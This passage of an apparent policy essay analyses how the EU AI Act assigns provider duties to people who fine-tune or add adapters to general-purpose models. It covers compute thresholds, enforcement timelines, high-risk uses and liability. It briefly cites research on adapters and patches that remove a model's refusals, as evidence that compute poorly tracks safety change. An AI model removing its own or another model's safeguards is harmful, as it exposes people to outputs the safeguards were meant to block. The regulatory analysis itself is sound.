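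*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, concludes that responsibility for someone else's smaller modification implicitly stays with the original provider. The exception is a modified model that someone places on the market under their own name or trademark. Orrick also notes that if the modification creates no new provider, perhaps nobody has to update the model's documentation, even though fine-tuning may have changed the model's biases and risks.

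The original provider of an open-weight model has mostly nominal responsibility, because it doesn't know who has trained adapters for the model and can't document each adapter's effects.

The rule may mean more for models with systemic risk, whose makers have to assess risks throughout the model's life. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original maker can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This suggests that the maker should foresee the effects of smaller ones, perhaps including adapters that remove refusals.

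The threshold is also only indicative. If someone published a small adapter that removed the refusals of an open-weight frontier model, the Commission could argue that the adapter significantly changed the model's systemic risk and treat its author as a provider. That argument would be hard to make about an 8-billion-parameter model, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Removing refusals also need not change a model's generality or capabilities, as Lermen and colleagues showed with Llama 2-Chat.

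*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways for a company to handle the uncertainty. The company can document every modification as though it were a provider, or wait until a modification clearly changes the model's behaviour or risks and be ready to defend that judgement. Documenting everything adds little work for a careful adapter operator, who already records what each adapter is and where it came from.

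### Is compute the right measure?

The best argument for the threshold is that a developer can often work out from two published figures, before training starts, whether a project will exceed it. The Commission considered it infeasible to list the capabilities that make a model general-purpose, and wanted a criterion that was simple to check. A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike, because training on the same data takes more compute on a larger model.

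According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those who modify a model become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", so most can build on existing models without an excessive burden. This most benefits small developers, such as a student who uploads an adapter trained over a weekend.

A threshold based on behaviour would be harder to apply. Wan and colleagues found that automated evaluators can disagree widely about the same answers, so the choice of evaluator could determine who counts as a provider.

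But the amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how its safety behaviour changed. In SafeTune's tests, short training runs with the same settings made one small Llama model lose either a few of its refusals or most of them, depending on the data. All of these runs would be far below the rule's compute threshold. The patch in *Safety Direction Adapter* changed refusals without any training. Endal and colleagues also argue that compute is a poor guide to risk in general, and add that downstream developers may be unable to estimate the original model's compute.

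The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy, and expects few current modifications to meet the criterion. The threshold makes much more sense for the documentation and copyright duties it mainly triggers than for deciding who should check that a model is still safe. Somebody who trains a model on trillions of new tokens has probably used a lot of copyrighted text and has a lot to document, even if the model still refuses harmful requests.

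In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured check for risks that the modification introduced or worsened. They would give small companies simpler ways to comply. For an adapter, that check could include comparing the model's refusals with the adapter on and off.

The comparison takes only a few minutes of GPU time, plus judging, so a duty to run it and publish the result would be a light burden. Requiring a pass would be harder to justify, because regulators would first have to choose the prompts and a judge, and researchers have not agreed on either.

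Regulators could instead put more duties on the base model's maker. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses requiring makers to monitor fine-tuning, restrict it, or revoke the access of customers who break the rules. This could work for models the maker hosts, but the maker can't revoke access from someone who has downloaded the weights.

### Revisions and enforcement in 2026

The one-third test appears to be unchanged, because Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, still cited the July 2025 guidelines as current in June 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, which looks like a mistake for 18 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

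The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Endal and colleagues point out that this leaves unclear what someone who substantially modifies one of those older models must do before then.

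No published decision seems to have applied the test to a modifier yet. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the procedural rules for fines were still a draft in October. Under that draft, the Commission would normally have five years to impose a fine, but any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years.

### Duties that depend on what the system is for

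An operator not covered by the rules for general-purpose models may still fall under those for high-risk systems, which apply regardless of the amount of training. Schnurr gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose system to build a tool for ranking job applicants. The company writes a prompt template and trains nothing, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. An operator who loaded a CV-ranking adapter for the same purpose would also become the provider of a high-risk system.

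Anyone who substantially modifies an already high-risk system becomes its provider. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the system's original conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the rules, and if it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Schnurr lists fine-tuning on different data and replacing guardrails among the changes that may affect compliance. Swapping an adapter could therefore make an operator the provider, unless the swap was planned for in the original assessment. Schnurr also suggests periodic reviews to catch small updates that together amount to a substantial modification. As of June 2026, the Commission had not published its guidance on substantial modification.

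Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, arrange for human oversight and make the system accurate and robust. Deployers who don't modify the system have lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and assigning people to oversee it.

These rules do not apply yet. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus, which received the Council's final approval on 29 June 2026 according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), postponed them. Mondaq gives the current dates:

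| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in products covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

A private operator's system already in service by then will be subject to the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A new adapter might be such a change.

Seth and colleagues' credit-risk assistant became more discriminatory after very little training, which shows why purpose can be a better trigger for legal duties than compute. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that could deny people a loan as a high-risk use, so a lender who used such an assistant to assess people in the EU would probably be covered by the high-risk rules from December 2027.

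Other duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of chatbots must tell people they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act* notes that these transparency duties are not limited to high-risk systems. An operator has to meet them whichever adapter is active, though they would not prevent a loss of refusals.

A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 comes closer to requiring refusals. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mondaq, it also prohibits placing a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such output. An operator whose adapter disabled an image model's safeguards could break this rule no matter how little training the adapter needed.

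The Commission's guidelines do not cover compensation for harm. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose model should count as a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, and so may have to pay for damage that defects cause. They also want the directive and the AI Act to define substantial modification in the same way.

They also suggest keeping a copy of the base model, so investigators can check whether it produces the same harmful output. With an unmerged adapter, the operator already has that copy and can repeat the request with the adapter off. If the harmful answer disappears, the adapter is the likely cause. The adapter's author and the operator may then disagree about which of them should have caught the problem. If the author is an anonymous account on a public hub, an injured person may be able to find only the operator.
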